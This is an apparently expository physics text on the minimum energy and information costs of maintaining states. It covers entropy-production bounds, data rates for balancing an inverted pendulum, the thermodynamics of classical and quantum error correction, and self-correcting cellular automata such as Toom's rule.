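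Holding a system in one particular state with a small error probability ε requires a minimum rate of entropy production that scales as −(1/τ) ln ε, in units of k, where τ is the average time the system would take to leave that state on its own. For very small ε, this term outweighs the effect of the energy gaps between the states. Reducing ε from one in a thousand to one in a trillion roughly quadruples the term. Perfect certainty would need infinite power, so the power needed depends on the allowed error probability even when the tolerance and duration stay the same.

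### Other ways of exerting control

The derivation so far covers a controller that adds transitions between a system's existing states. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2018) extends it to three other arrangements.

A controller can add new states, such as an intermediate in which a molecule is attached to a catalyst. The minimum power then shrinks in proportion to the fraction of time the system spends in its original states. A system could keep the right ratio of good to bad states using almost no power by spending nearly all its time in the added states, but it would then do almost none of its work. So Horowitz and England treat the fraction of time spent in the original states as part of the specification.

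A separate device can also monitor the system and change its behaviour according to the system's state, as a thermostat does, while the system's own transition rates stay the same. The system and device together still can't produce less entropy than the original bound, though feedback may be a practical way of reaching it.

Chemical control can involve a reservoir that adds and removes molecules. If a system's own reactions convert one species into another without changing the total number of molecules, the total never relaxes by itself. A controller can then, in principle, hold the total at any value without using power, just as a sealed wall holds a gas. Power is needed only to keep the proportions of the species away from their equilibrium values for that total.

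### Changing the energies instead

All these results assume that the controller leaves the energies of the original states alone. Horowitz and colleagues point out that if someone can change them, the minimum upkeep is zero. The recipe is to give each state i the energy

E_i = −kT ln p_i

where p_i is the probability it should have. The target distribution is then the equilibrium distribution, and the system stays in it without any further supply. Changing the energies takes work, but only once.

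In the two-state example with r = 1,000, the good state would have to lie 6.9 kT below the bad one instead of 10 kT above it. Slowly raising the bad state's energy by the required 16.9 kT takes only about 10 kT of work, because the system has mostly left that state by the time the two energies are equal. Driving the system with the old energies unchanged would use more than 10 kT in one second.

The bound on upkeep therefore applies to a given set of energies and transition rates, not to a target state as such. Whether the exception applies depends on what the designer can change. Horowitz and England caution that setting every energy separately generally requires very fine control, which is often unavailable. The new energies also have to last. A chemical bond or a shelf keeps its shape without a power supply, but the two wells that held the bead vanish when the laser is turned off. If the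 energy landscape itself needs power, making the target an equilibrium state only moves the upkeep elsewhere.

The choice between the two methods can matter a great deal in a cell. Horowitz and colleagues calculate the cost of keeping a protein inside a cube one micrometre across with no membrane round it and no attraction to hold it there. The protein diffuses at 26 square micrometres per second, and the minimum is

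power = 3kT D_p (2π/L)²

where D_p is the diffusion coefficient and L the side of the cube. This comes to about 3,000 kT per second, or roughly 100 ATP molecules per second for each protein. They put this at between 1 and 100 times the heat that a fast-growing microbe gives off per protein. Even this figure assumes the cheapest distribution, in which the protein is most often near the centre and almost never at the edge. A uniform distribution with a sharp edge would require infinite power, since diffusion blurs a sharp edge immediately.

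Proteins that attract one another can gather into droplets without a continuous supply of energy, because the gathered state is then the equilibrium. There is evidence that some membrane-free compartments in cells form this way. Using energy to hold the proteins together instead would leave them freer to move, because attraction slows their diffusion.

Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Thermodynamic cost of locally maintaining a steady state*, points out that the entropy production needed to maintain a given state is "ill-defined" unless one specifies the permitted means. Any distribution that gives every arrangement some probability is the equilibrium of some set of energies, so with no restrictions the minimum is always zero. Gopalakrishnan studies the case where each part of the system may interact only with parts nearby, as in most materials.

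His main example is a chain of sites in which the value at one site depends directly on values up to about ξ sites away. Long-range forces could make this pattern an equilibrium, which would need no power to maintain. If there are no such forces and each heat bath acts only on neighbouring sites, the chain needs baths at two different temperatures, with heat flowing between them through the chain. Maintaining the pattern then produces at least about kξ²/2 of entropy per site in the time a small disturbance takes to die away, which is about 50k for a range of 10 sites and 200k for a range of 20. The proof covers systems with linear forces and Gaussian noise. The minimum for more general interacting systems is an open problem.

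### Balancing an unstable object

An inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a pivot, has no barrier around its upright position. A small tilt grows with time t as exp(at), with a ≈ √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the rod. For a one-metre rod, a is about 3.1 per second, so a tilt grows 23-fold each second.

Any uncertainty about the tilt grows just as fast. If a controller knows the angle to within a tenth of a degree and then receives no further measurements, a second later it knows the angle only to within 2.3 degrees, however well it has calculated its pushes. To stop the uncertainty growing, each second's measurements must distinguish at least 23 possibilities, which takes log₂ 23 ≈ 4.5 bits. This is an instance of the data-rate theorem of control theory. Baillieul (1999), in *Feedback Designs for Controlling Device Arrays with Communication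 Channel Bandwidth Constraints*, gives the requirement for a system with one unstable direction as

R > a log₂ e

where R is the flow of information in bits per second. Shorter rods fall faster and need more: his example is a one-millimetre pendulum, which needs 144 bits per second. The strength of the motor doesn't enter the formula. A more powerful push can't make up for not knowing which way the rod is leaning.

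The theorem guarantees only that the tilt stays within some limit, which can be wide. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a system whose deviation is multiplied by a factor G at each time step, with a new disturbance added. If G is less than 2, one bit per step is enough, and it need only indicate which side of the target the system is on. If the disturbances are no larger than B, this keeps the deviation below B/(1 − G/2), which is 4B when G is 1.5 and 20B when G is 1.9. Keeping the deviation within a smaller limit takes more bits.

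Kostina and colleagues also prove that one bit is still enough even when disturbances are occasionally very large. Every so often the controller uses its bit to check whether the deviation has left the expected range. If it has, the controller stops pushing and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again.

Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theorem on a real pendulum, an 18-centimetre sheet of plywood steered by two small propellers. The theorem's minimum for this pendulum was 10.56 bits per second, but they balanced it with messages containing only 8.66 bits per second. Their sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far, so the timing of each message also carried information, which counts toward the minimum. When they increased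 the delay between sensor and controller, the timing became less informative and the messages had to contain more bits.

The data-rate theorem sets a minimum information rate but does not by itself set a minimum power. One way to get a power from it is to assume that each bit dissipates the Landauer bound of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 4.5 bits per second, a one-metre pendulum then needs about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts. The factors log₂ e and ln 2 cancel, so the power for any such pendulum is its growth rate a times kT, or about 3.1 kT per second here.

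This step assumes that the controller has limited memory and must erase each measurement to make room for the next. A controller with a large blank memory could postpone erasure until the memory was full. The step also assumes that the erased bits are random and that erasure at 300 kelvin reaches the Landauer bound, although reliable erasure takes more energy. It leaves out the energy used to sense, send the messages and push the rod. One watt, a modest figure for a small motor, is nearly 10²⁰ times the resulting minimum power.

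However, frequent measurement reduces the mechanical work. A one-kilogram weight at the top of a light one-metre rod loses about 20 joules if it falls all the way to the bottom, and a controller that waited for it to fall would have to supply that energy every time. If the controller acts when the rod has tilted by a hundredth of a radian, the weight has lost only half a millijoule. A description with two states, up and down, does not capture this reduction because it leaves out the positions in between.

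The figure of 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts also applies only if the rod stays unstable. A stiff enough spring at the pivot makes the upright position an energy minimum, so small tilts no longer grow. The required data rate then falls to zero, and the rod stays up without measurements or power.

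## What does error correction cost, and where does the entropy go?

A high barrier slows the loss of a state, and a driven route reverses losses as they happen, but both act on the object that holds the state. Error correction instead spreads the information over several objects, compares them from time to time and repairs any that have changed. It needs clean memory as well as energy, because each comparison leaves a record that must be cleared before the next one.

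### One cycle of repair

The simplest scheme stores one bit as three copies, 000 or 111, and keeps two spare bits set to 00 for the record. A cycle has five steps:

1. Store the value three times, for example as 000.
2. Wait. Noise may flip a copy, say the middle one, leaving 010.
3. Compare the copies. Set the first record bit to 1 if copies one and two differ, and the second to 1 if copies two and three differ. For 010 the record reads 11.
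4. Infer the damage and reverse it. A record of 10 points to the first copy, 11 to the middle one, 01 to the last, and 00 means that no copy needs repair.
5. Erase the record, so that the two bits are ready for the next comparison.

Engineers call the record the syndrome. It says nothing about the stored value, since 010 and 101 both give 11.

To follow the entropy through the cycle, suppose the stored value is known, noise flips at most one copy, and H is the uncertainty about which copy, if any, it flipped.

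| After this step | Entropy of the copies | Entropy of the record | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | H | 0 | H |
| Comparing | H | H | H |
| Repairing | 0 | H | H |
| Erasing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the copies doesn't raise the total entropy, because anyone who reads the record of the comparison knows the state of the copies. Comparing and repairing are reversible in principle, so only erasing the record has to release heat. Landauer's principle sets the minimum at kT ln 2 for each bit of the record's entropy, H. Correction moves the disorder from the copies into the record, and erasure moves it into the surroundings.

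Landi, Fonseca de Oliveira and Buksman (2019), in *Thermodynamic analysis of quantum error correcting engines*, describe the three-bit code as a heat engine with four strokes: encoding, noise, correction and reset. Their version involves no measurement. A reversible gate repairs the data bit and leaves the disorder in the two extra copies, so the reset stroke must remove the entropy those copies have gained. They also find that, to leading order, the work the correcting gate does on the data bit is equal and opposite to the heat the noise put into it. So if a damaged bit has less energy than a sound one, the repair must supply the difference, in addition to the work needed to reset the extra copies.

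Heat engines that use measurement and feedback can exceed the Carnot efficiency, the usual upper limit, because the controller uses information about the system. Danageozian, Wilde and Buscemi (2021) show in *Thermodynamic Constraints on Quantum Information Gain and Error Correction* that, under certain assumptions, the further an error-correcting engine exceeds this limit, the less faithfully it can restore the data.

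### Three copies, with and without repair

Suppose each copy has a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, and a damaged copy stays damaged and looks like a sound one. A single copy lasts 10 years on average. With three copies and a majority vote, the value is lost when the second copy fails. The first failure comes after 1/(3 × 0.1) = 3.3 years on average and the second after another 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 years, so the mean life is 8.3 years. With five copies, the mean life falls to 7.8 years.

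Redundancy without repair helps at first. The chance of losing the value within a year is 2.5 percent with three copies and 9.5 percent with one. The advantage disappears after 6.9 years, when each copy is as likely to be wrong as right. From then on, a majority vote among the three copies is less reliable than a single copy.

Repair works by stopping damage from accumulating. If someone checks the copies at intervals of Δt and restores any odd one out, the value is lost only when two copies fail within the same interval. The chance of this is about 3(λΔt)² per interval, where λ is the hazard rate of one copy, so the mean life is about

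1/(3λ²Δt)

With daily checks this comes to about 12,000 years, from copies that last 10 years each.

The entropy to be removed is small. Each copy fails on a given day with probability p = 0.00027, so the record has an entropy of about 3p log₂(e/p), or 0.011 bits. That adds up to 4.0 bits a year, for which the Landauer bound is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin. The entropy is low because the record is 00 on more than 99.9 percent of days, so a long run of records can be compressed almost to nothing before erasure. A simpler machine resets both bits every day, using the same procedure whatever their values. It erases 730 bits a year, which takes at least 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, over 180 times as much.

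| Interval between checks | Mean life | Least entropy removed per year | Record bits erased per year without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 8.3 years | 0 | 0 |
| One year | 39 years | 1.2 bits | 2 |
| One month | 400 years | 2.5 bits | 24 |
| One day | 12,000 years | 4.0 bits | 730 |
| One hour | 290,000 years | 5.4 bits | 17,520 |
| One minute | 17.5 million years | 7.1 bits | 525,600 × 2 |

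Once checks are frequent, checking ten times as often makes the value last ten times as long and raises the minimum entropy by only about one bit a year. The minimum power for holding a single system away from equilibrium also grew with the logarithm of the reliability. But without compression, the number of erased bits also rises tenfold, so adding copies extends the lifetime with far fewer erasures than adding checks. Five copies checked daily last about 13 million years and need 1,460 erasures a year, while three copies need about a million erasures a year to last a little longer.

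These figures exclude the energy needed for the repair itself. If a damaged copy has 20 kT less energy than an intact one, restoring 0.3 copies a year takes at least 6 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is more than twice the minimum for erasing the record.

They also assume that the copies fail independently, so that no fire destroys all three at once, and that checking never corrupts the stored value. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting it, the hazard rate becomes 3λ²Δt + 10⁻⁶/Δt, which is lowest when checks are about two days apart. The mean life is then about 2,900 years, and checking more often shortens it.

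### Why clean bits have to keep arriving

Each cycle starts with two clean record bits, and only the erasure has to release heat. In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (1996) prove that a long computation cannot avoid erasure by using only reversible gates and supplying all the clean bits at the start. In their model, every bit, in use or idle, flips with probability p at each time step.

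Their proof tracks the information in the machine, defined as the number of bits n minus their entropy in bits:

1. At the start the information is n, since every bit has a definite value.
2. A reversible gate only rearranges the possible states, so it leaves the information unchanged.
3. Noise multiplies the information by at most (1 − 2p)². For a single bit, let δ be the difference between the probabilities of its two values. Noise shrinks δ by the factor 1 − 2p, and for small δ the information is proportional to δ².
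4. After m steps, at most (1 − 2p)²ᵐ n bits of information are left in the whole machine.

If p is 1 percent, a machine with a million bits has less than one bit of information left after 342 steps. A machine with a billion bits reaches that point after only 513 steps. Soon afterwards the output is practically a coin toss, whatever the input was.

A machine can therefore run for longer only if its size grows exponentially with the number of steps. Aharonov and colleagues show that such a machine works if p is small enough. For a computation of d steps, it starts with 3ᵈ copies of each bit. At every step it takes majority votes in groups of three and continues with only the third of the bits that hold the results, leaving the entropy in the rest. Forty steps would take about 10¹⁹ copies of each bit, so in practice the machine needs a continuing supply of clean bits during the computation.

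Aharonov and colleagues stress that the result depends closely on the model. The limit disappears if blank bits can be connected at any time. It also disappears if noise affects only gates, because blank bits then stay clean until they are used. A large enough stock of well-protected blank bits could therefore support a long computation without erasure until the stock ran out.

### What the theorem means for storage

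Time in the theorem is measured in steps of noise rather than years, and the theorem doesn't give a minimum power for keeping a record. A bit behind a barrier of 70 kT may go billions of years without flipping, and needs no clean bits or repair during that time. The theorem matters when noise reaches the bits and the record has to last longer than the individual bits do.

*How long can a quantum memory withstand depolarizing noise?* (Pastawski, Kay and colleagues, 2009) applies the same argument to storage. In its model, noise replaces each bit with a random one at a rate r. If nothing removes entropy, a memory of N bits holds less than half a bit of information after a time ln(2N)/r. Storing N copies of one bit and taking a single majority vote at the end also gives a lifetime that grows with the logarithm of N. Unlike in the three-copy example, the copies never become mostly wrong, because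 the noise can also flip wrong copies back. The surplus of correct copies shrinks as exp(−rt), and the vote is reliable as long as the surplus is clearly larger than the random scatter, which gives a lifetime of roughly ln(N)/(2r). If r is 0.1 per year, a million unrepaired copies last about 70 years, while three copies repaired daily last nearly 50,000 years.

In *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs*, Baumann, Stein and Linnhoff-Popien (2026) study how many clean quantum bits, or qubits, a noisy system needs per step to retain an input. In their systems, noise acts on all the qubits, and k of them are replaced by fresh ones at every step. The longest possible memory grows exponentially with k and doesn't depend on the size of the system. Keeping an input for T steps therefore takes a number of fresh qubits per step proportional to log T. The proven upper and lower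 limits on memory length have different exponents, so the exact number of fresh qubits needed is still unknown.

In one example system that comes near this limit, each copy of the stored value has a 5 percent chance of flipping per step, and the system uses fresh qubits to rewrite the majority value. With five fresh qubits per step, the memory lasts more than 300 steps, and with fifteen it lasts more than two million. Without a majority vote, the same copies hold the value for at most 53 steps. Fresh qubits alone don't help, since standard designs that use them only for new input lose stored information within about 20 steps.

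The limit doesn't apply if a classical controller measures the system and acts on the results, because the controller's memory can take up entropy outside the system being counted. The limit also changes if the noise cools the qubits, pushing them towards a low-energy state instead of randomising them. *Quantum Refrigerator* (2013) shows that a closed machine can use such noise to make its own clean qubits, even if the surroundings are very hot. *Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise* (2024) describes how to reset a qubit by exposing spare qubits to the noise until they settle, concentrating their remaining entropy in some of them, and swapping in one of the purified qubits. This still takes free energy, because reversible gates acting on a system at equilibrium can never lower its average energy, and concentrating the entropy raises it. The surroundings then carry the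 heat away.

Entropy also has to leave the memory. Pastawski and colleagues point out that noise creates entropy throughout a memory's volume, but the entropy can leave only through the surface, and at a limited speed. They suspect, but don't prove, that this prevents a large block of qubits with only local interactions from protecting itself by reversible operations.

### Fault tolerance with reversible gates

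Reversible computing could avoid most of the heat that ordinary logic produces, but correcting errors offsets part of that reduction. Levitin and Toffoli show in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing* that the minimum heat from correcting errors is the entropy of the errors times the temperature of the surroundings. They also find that, for a fixed error probability, the heat produced per second grows with the square of the computing speed.

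Boykin and Roychowdhury's *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic* gives a design that stores each bit as three copies and adds six blank bits. Three gates spread the value over all nine bits, and three majority gates then gather it into three repaired copies. The other six bits carry away the entropy, and the machine resets them. A single faulty gate anywhere in the circuit damages at most one of the three copies, which the next round repairs. If the chance that a gate fails is below 1/165, the coded operation is more reliable than the gates it is made of. This threshold rises to 1/108 if the blank bits are practically free of errors.

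Repeating the construction, so that each copy is itself a set of three copies, lowers the error rate very quickly. After k levels it is at most

ρ(g/ρ)^(2ᵏ)

When g is a tenth of the 1/108 threshold, two levels are enough for a computation of a million gates. Each gate becomes 441 gates, and each bit becomes 81 bits.

The entropy released per coded gate also grows exponentially with the number of levels. An ordinary irreversible gate built from reversible parts releases about 1.5 bits of entropy, so reversible logic loses its thermodynamic advantage if error correction releases more than this. For a gate error rate g of 1 percent, Boykin and Roychowdhury put the limit at about two levels. The limit rises as gates become more reliable, but only in proportion to log(1/g).

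### Quantum memories

A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and measuring it would destroy that combination. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit either, which rules out storing three copies. A quantum code instead spreads the qubit's state over several entangled qubits and measures only comparisons between them. As in the three-copy code, the comparisons reveal the damage but not the stored value. They must detect flips between 0 and 1 as well as changes in the relation between the 0 and 1 parts.

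Waiting until the end to decode works even less well for qubits than for ordinary bits. Pastawski and colleagues show that without any operations during storage, a qubit lasts at most ln 3/r, or about 1.1/r, however many qubits encode it. Reversible operations can extend this to a time proportional to log N by decoding nested codes one layer at a time, which leaves most of the entropy in qubits that are then no longer used. The growth is logarithmic because each added layer multiplies the number of qubits, by five with a five-qubit code, but adds only a fixed time. Long storage under this kind of noise therefore depends on repeated checks and a supply of clean qubits.

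In *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction*, Czartowski and Binder (2026) calculate the least work needed to erase the results of the checks and show that it depends on the form in which the machine stores them. If a decoder reduces the results to a label that names the correction, erasing that label takes less work than erasing the result of each check separately, because the results of different checks are often correlated and different errors may call for the same correction.

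For a small error probability, a code of N qubits in which every single-qubit error has its own label gives a label entropy of about 3Np(1 − ln p), in units of k. Here p is the probability of each of the three basic errors on a qubit. Their formulas give these values for four small codes at p = 0.0001, each protecting one qubit against any single error:

| Code | Physical qubits | Entropy of the label | Entropy of the checks, counted separately | Number of checks |
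|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-qubit code | 5 | 0.022 bits | 0.038 bits | 4 |
| Steane code | 7 | 0.031 bits | 0.056 bits | 6 |
| Shor code | 9 | 0.038 bits | 0.057 bits | 8 |
| Surface code, 3 × 3 grid | 9 | 0.039 bits | 0.058 bits | 8 |

Hardware that resets every check result as if it were random erases one full bit per check, more than a hundred times the minimum in each case. Larger Shor codes have a lower label cost per physical qubit than surface codes, but surface codes generally need less total work to reach the same reliability.

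Czartowski and Binder leave out the energy used by the gates, the control electronics, the refrigeration and the computer that interprets the checks. They also consider only single rounds of error correction. Successive rounds in a real machine are correlated, and those correlations could lower the minimum.

### Heat, errors and the power of real machines

Heat from erasure can cause errors. Superconducting qubits work at around 10 millikelvin, and their error rate rises as they warm. More errors require more frequent correction, which releases more heat. Bilokur, Gopalakrishnan and Majidy (2025), in *Thermodynamic limitations on fault-tolerant quantum computing*, model this loop for a layer of qubits on a silicon slab with a refrigerator underneath. If cooling is strong enough, the temperature levels off and the error rate stays below the threshold for correction to work. Below a critical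 cooling strength, the temperature keeps rising until correction fails.

They apply the model to a machine with 20 million qubits, the estimated number needed to break a 2048-bit encryption key. Without cooling, the computation fails within seconds, but with the cooling power of a standard laboratory refrigerator, the temperature stabilises. The uncooled computation fails so quickly largely because they assume very frequent correction. By their formulas, rounds are about a nanosecond apart at 10 millikelvin and only a few picoseconds apart at 50 millikelvin, while a round on present superconducting hardware takes about a microsecond. At one round per microsecond, erasure heat would take about 15 hours to warm the slab to the failure point. The conclusion that this heat need not prevent large machines is therefore stronger than the simulation suggests, although the calculation includes only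 the Landauer minimum.

Current quantum computers avoid this loop because they store and erase check results in ordinary computers outside the refrigerator. Bilokur and colleagues expect machines with millions of qubits to need error correction on the chip.

The minimum heat from erasure is tiny compared with the power the equipment uses. Resetting 20 million qubits once per microsecond releases at least 2 × 10⁻¹² watts at 10 millikelvin. Erasing at low temperature doesn't reduce the overall minimum, because a refrigerator has to pump the entropy up to room temperature. By Levitin and Toffoli's formula, the heat that reaches a room at 300 kelvin is at least 6 × 10⁻⁸ watts. A single dilution refrigerator, the type that cools superconducting qubits, draws roughly ten kilowatts, more than 10¹¹ times as much. A machine of this size would probably need many of them. The compressors use nearly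 all of this power whether or not any qubit has an error.

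## Can many interacting parts preserve a state without an outside controller?

The error-correcting schemes described so far mostly rely on something outside the memory to find and repair damage. A large group of simple parts, each responding only to its neighbours, can protect a stored value without an outside controller. A magnet does this without power. Other arrangements need a continuing supply of free energy, but they also withstand disturbances that favour one value over the other.

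### A magnet as a memory

The Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet, is a square grid of spins that each point up or down. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they point opposite ways, so flipping a spin that is aligned with all four of its neighbours raises the energy by 8J. Below a critical temperature, where kT is about 2.27J, most spins point the same way, and the direction of the majority stores one bit.

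If kT equals J, a single flip takes 8 kT, which is a very low barrier for a memory. At any moment heat has reversed about one spin in 3,000, but each of these soon flips back because its neighbours make the original direction lower in energy. To reverse the whole grid, noise has to create a band of reversed spins that stretches across it, and the energy of the band's two edges grows with their length. In the exact solution of the model, this barrier is about 3.5 kT per row for a grid whose opposite sides are joined. A grid of 20 by 20 spins has a barrier of about 69 kT, enough to hold a bit for more than ten billion years if each attempt takes a nanosecond. Each extra row and column multiplies the lifetime by about 30.

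The grid needs no power because it is in equilibrium with its surroundings, apart from the choice of direction. It can also repair some damage that doesn't come from heat. A particle of radiation that reverses a spin also raises the grid's energy, so the disturbance supplies the free energy for the repair.

A single row of spins can't preserve a state without an outside controller. Drechsler, Oreg and Aharonov (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes*, note that one-dimensional systems with local rules and detailed balance lose their information at any positive noise rate. A stretch of reversed spins has two ends whatever its length, so it can grow without more energy.

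### How a small bias reverses the magnet

Suppose the grid points up and a weak magnetic field favours down. Each spin that turns down lowers its energy in the field by 2h, where h is the field strength in units of energy. A round droplet of reversed spins with radius R then has an energy of about

E(R) = 2πRσ − 2πR²h

where σ is the energy per unit length of the droplet's edge, about 1.7J at this temperature. The edge term dominates for small droplets, which shrink. The field term dominates for large ones, which grow until they cover the grid. The energy peaks at a radius of σ/2h, where it equals πσ²/2h.

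| Field h | Radius beyond which a droplet grows | Barrier when kT = J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2J | 4 spins | 23 kT |
| 0.1J | 9 spins | 47 kT |
| 0.05J | 17 spins | 94 kT |

This barrier doesn't depend on the size of the grid. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, report that without a field, the time the grid takes to relax grows exponentially with its width, while at any fixed field it stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the width. In weak fields, the disfavoured state still lasts for a time proportional to exp(C/h), where C depends on the temperature. A magnet in a weak enough field can therefore hold its bit for a very long time without power, but adding spins no longer helps.

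Stahl, Lake and Khemani (2026) point out in *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* that this weakness affects every equilibrium system that stores its value in a locally visible quantity such as magnetisation. As a practical example, they note that stray fields from neighbouring bits can cause a bias in a dense magnetic memory.

### Toom's rule

Toom's rule, a different local rule, removes the weakness. Each cell of a grid holds a 0 or a 1, and at each step it takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025) reports that Andrei Toom proved in 1974 that the rule, which other researchers had introduced and simulated in 1969, withstands noise.

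A grid of 0s contains a three-by-three island of 1s, and all cells update at once. The table shows the island's nine cells, with north at the top and east on the right.

| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 111 | 110 | 100 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| Middle | 111 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 000 | 000 |
| Bottom | 111 | 111 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 000 |

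In the first step, only the north-eastern corner cell has two 0s among its three inputs, so only that cell changes. The cells on the next diagonal then have two 0s among their inputs and change in the second step, and so on. A square island n cells wide disappears in 2n − 1 steps, so an island of a million cells takes 1,999 steps.

The rule erases islands of any shape. Any island fits inside a right-angled triangle with a vertical side on the west, a horizontal side on the south and a sloping side facing north-east. Cells just west of the triangle stay correct because they and their northern neighbours are correct, and cells just south of it stay correct because they and their eastern neighbours are correct. Cells on the sloping side become correct because their northern and eastern neighbours are both correct. The sloping side therefore moves inwards at every step while the other two sides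 stay put, until the triangle disappears.

A majority vote among a cell and its four neighbours doesn't give a robust memory. Each corner cell of a square island agrees with two of its neighbours, so it keeps its state by three votes to two and the island never shrinks. Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*. If all cells update together, a majority vote within a three-by-three block gives a robust memory exactly when the set of voting cells is not symmetric under a half-turn.

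### Why the rule withstands bias, and why it needs power

A bias makes an island of the favoured value grow outwards at a steady speed. In the Ising model without a field, the edge of an island of radius R moves inwards at a speed proportional to 1/R, so the island disappears in a time proportional to R². Even a weak bias therefore makes a large enough island grow. Under Toom's rule, the island's sloping side moves inwards at a speed that does not depend on the island's size. If the noise is weak enough, this speed exceeds the outward speed caused by the bias, and islands of every size shrink.

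Simulations in *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata* (2023) confirm that both stored values are stable over a range of temperatures and fields. For unbiased noise, Lake and Ro put the limit at the point where a random value replaces the result of the vote in about 14 percent of updates.

Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, proves stability for a three-dimensional construction that runs many copies of a one-dimensional computation and applies Toom's vote across the copies. If each update fails with probability at most ε, the argument runs as follows:

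1. If a cell is wrong and its last update did not fail, votes one step earlier must have included at least two wrong cells.
2. Tracing those errors back in time gives a branching tree that ends in failed updates. Because the rule shrinks triangles, a tree with n failures has at most 4(n − 1) links.
3. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with n, but the probability of n particular failures is at most εⁿ. For small enough ε, the large trees contribute almost nothing.

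On an infinite grid, the probability that a given cell is wrong then stays below 96ε at all times. The proof requires ε to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is far lower than the limit found in simulations of the two-dimensional rule. On a finite grid, the bound has an extra term that grows with time. If ε is smaller still, this term shrinks exponentially as the width of the grid increases.

No system at equilibrium can follow Toom's rule. Under detailed balance, any two spins influence each other equally, but under Toom's rule a cell responds to its northern and eastern neighbours without affecting them in return. Both values also remain stable under a bias, whereas an equilibrium system would have only one stable value. A grid that follows the rule must therefore dissipate free energy for as long as it runs.

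How long the state lasts also depends on the grid's edges. Lake and Ro point out that if the edges are open, the cell in the north-eastern corner has no neighbours to correct it. When noise biased towards 1 flips that cell, it stays at 1, and the error spreads west and south. The lifetime then grows only linearly with the grid's width, instead of exponentially.

### Memory in one dimension

In a row of cells, the edge of an island of errors looks the same locally as the edge of a correct region, so a simple local rule cannot identify the island. In 2001 Peter Gács published a one-dimensional automaton that solves this problem using what Lake and Ro call "hierarchical self-simulation". Groups of cells act as larger cells that follow the same kind of rule, groups of those act as still larger cells, and each level corrects errors too big for the level below. Drechsler and colleagues describe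 the automaton as reliable against general local noise below some threshold, and attribute this reliability to its irreversible rules. It is so complicated that, according to Lake and Ro, even simulating it has proved prohibitively difficult.

### Newer rules, with and without a shared clock

Lake and Ro's squeezing codes erase islands in another way. In the simplest version, called R, cells with one value convert their neighbours to the north and south, and cells with the other value convert those to the east and west. Islands of the first value grow taller and narrower until they disappear, and islands of the second grow wider and flatter until they do too. An island can therefore get larger before it disappears.

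Lake and Ro prove that four such codes are robust when all cells update simultaneously. Simultaneous updates require a clock that reaches every cell and is immune to noise, which few physical systems have. In simulations where cells updated at independent random times, three codes still worked, but R's noise limit fell from about 15 percent to about 3 percent. The fourth code became disordered even without noise. It needed roughly 38 percent or more of its cells to update together at each step.

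Chakraborty and Lee have since proved that R is stable with independent update times. They group cells into blocks and follow each block over a stretch of time. Apart from rare failures, large enough blocks lose errors at least as reliably as a rule known to erase every island, so Toom's theorem applies. The proof holds even if the two kinds of conversion happen at different rates. They also introduce a rule that works in both two and three dimensions, whereas R fails in three.

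Pajouheshgar and colleagues used machine learning to search for rules, because a rule that depends on a three-by-three block can take any of 2⁵¹² forms, too many to test one by one. They trained small neural networks to erase large islands of errors under noise, then converted each network into a rule for cells with two values. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced rules that made robust memories, and none of these rules was a majority vote. All 37 remained robust in simulations where cells updated at independent times, although training had used only simultaneous updates.

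The amount of noise these rules could withstand depended strongly on its bias. One five-cell majority vote, in which cells updated at independent times, tolerated about 26 percent unbiased noise but only 4 percent when all the noise favoured one value. Another rule worked only with noise. Without it, small islands of one value never disappeared, but moderate noise biased towards the other value broke them up.

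### Running a rule on a temperature difference

These results specify what each cell does but not the physical process that makes it happen. Stahl and colleagues describe one based on the Brownian ratchet, a device that uses a temperature difference to turn random thermal motion into motion in one direction. They prove that a ratchet made of many spins can imitate, with arbitrarily small error, any local rule whose cells update at independent times. A system whose energies change periodically can do the same for rules whose cells update simultaneously. Neither system requires measuring individual cells.

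Their ratchet for Toom's rule has two layers of spins, one in contact with a hot bath and the other with a cold bath. Each hot spin has a coupling of strength J to the cold spin at its own site and weaker couplings, of strength K/2 each, to the cold spins to the north and east. J is slightly larger than K. A correction takes place in two stages:

1. If the cold spins to the north and east both disagree with a hot spin, flipping the hot spin takes only 2(J − K), which the hot bath readily supplies. If either of them agrees, flipping takes at least 2J and rarely happens.
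2. The cold spin at the same site then flips to match the hot one and releases energy into the cold bath, which is too cold to reverse the step.

At the corner of an island, these two flips together move 2(J − K) of heat from the hot bath to the cold one without changing the spins' energy.

Stahl and colleagues simulated the two layers and measured the strongest field under which an island of the value favoured by the field still shrank. For small temperature differences, this field grew roughly in proportion to the difference. At equal temperatures the model is an ordinary Ising magnet, which has no true resistance to a field, though islands of limited size still shrink in very weak ones. Without a field, the equal-temperature model still holds its bit if it is cold enough, so the memory itself needs no power and the heat flow is needed only to resist a bias.

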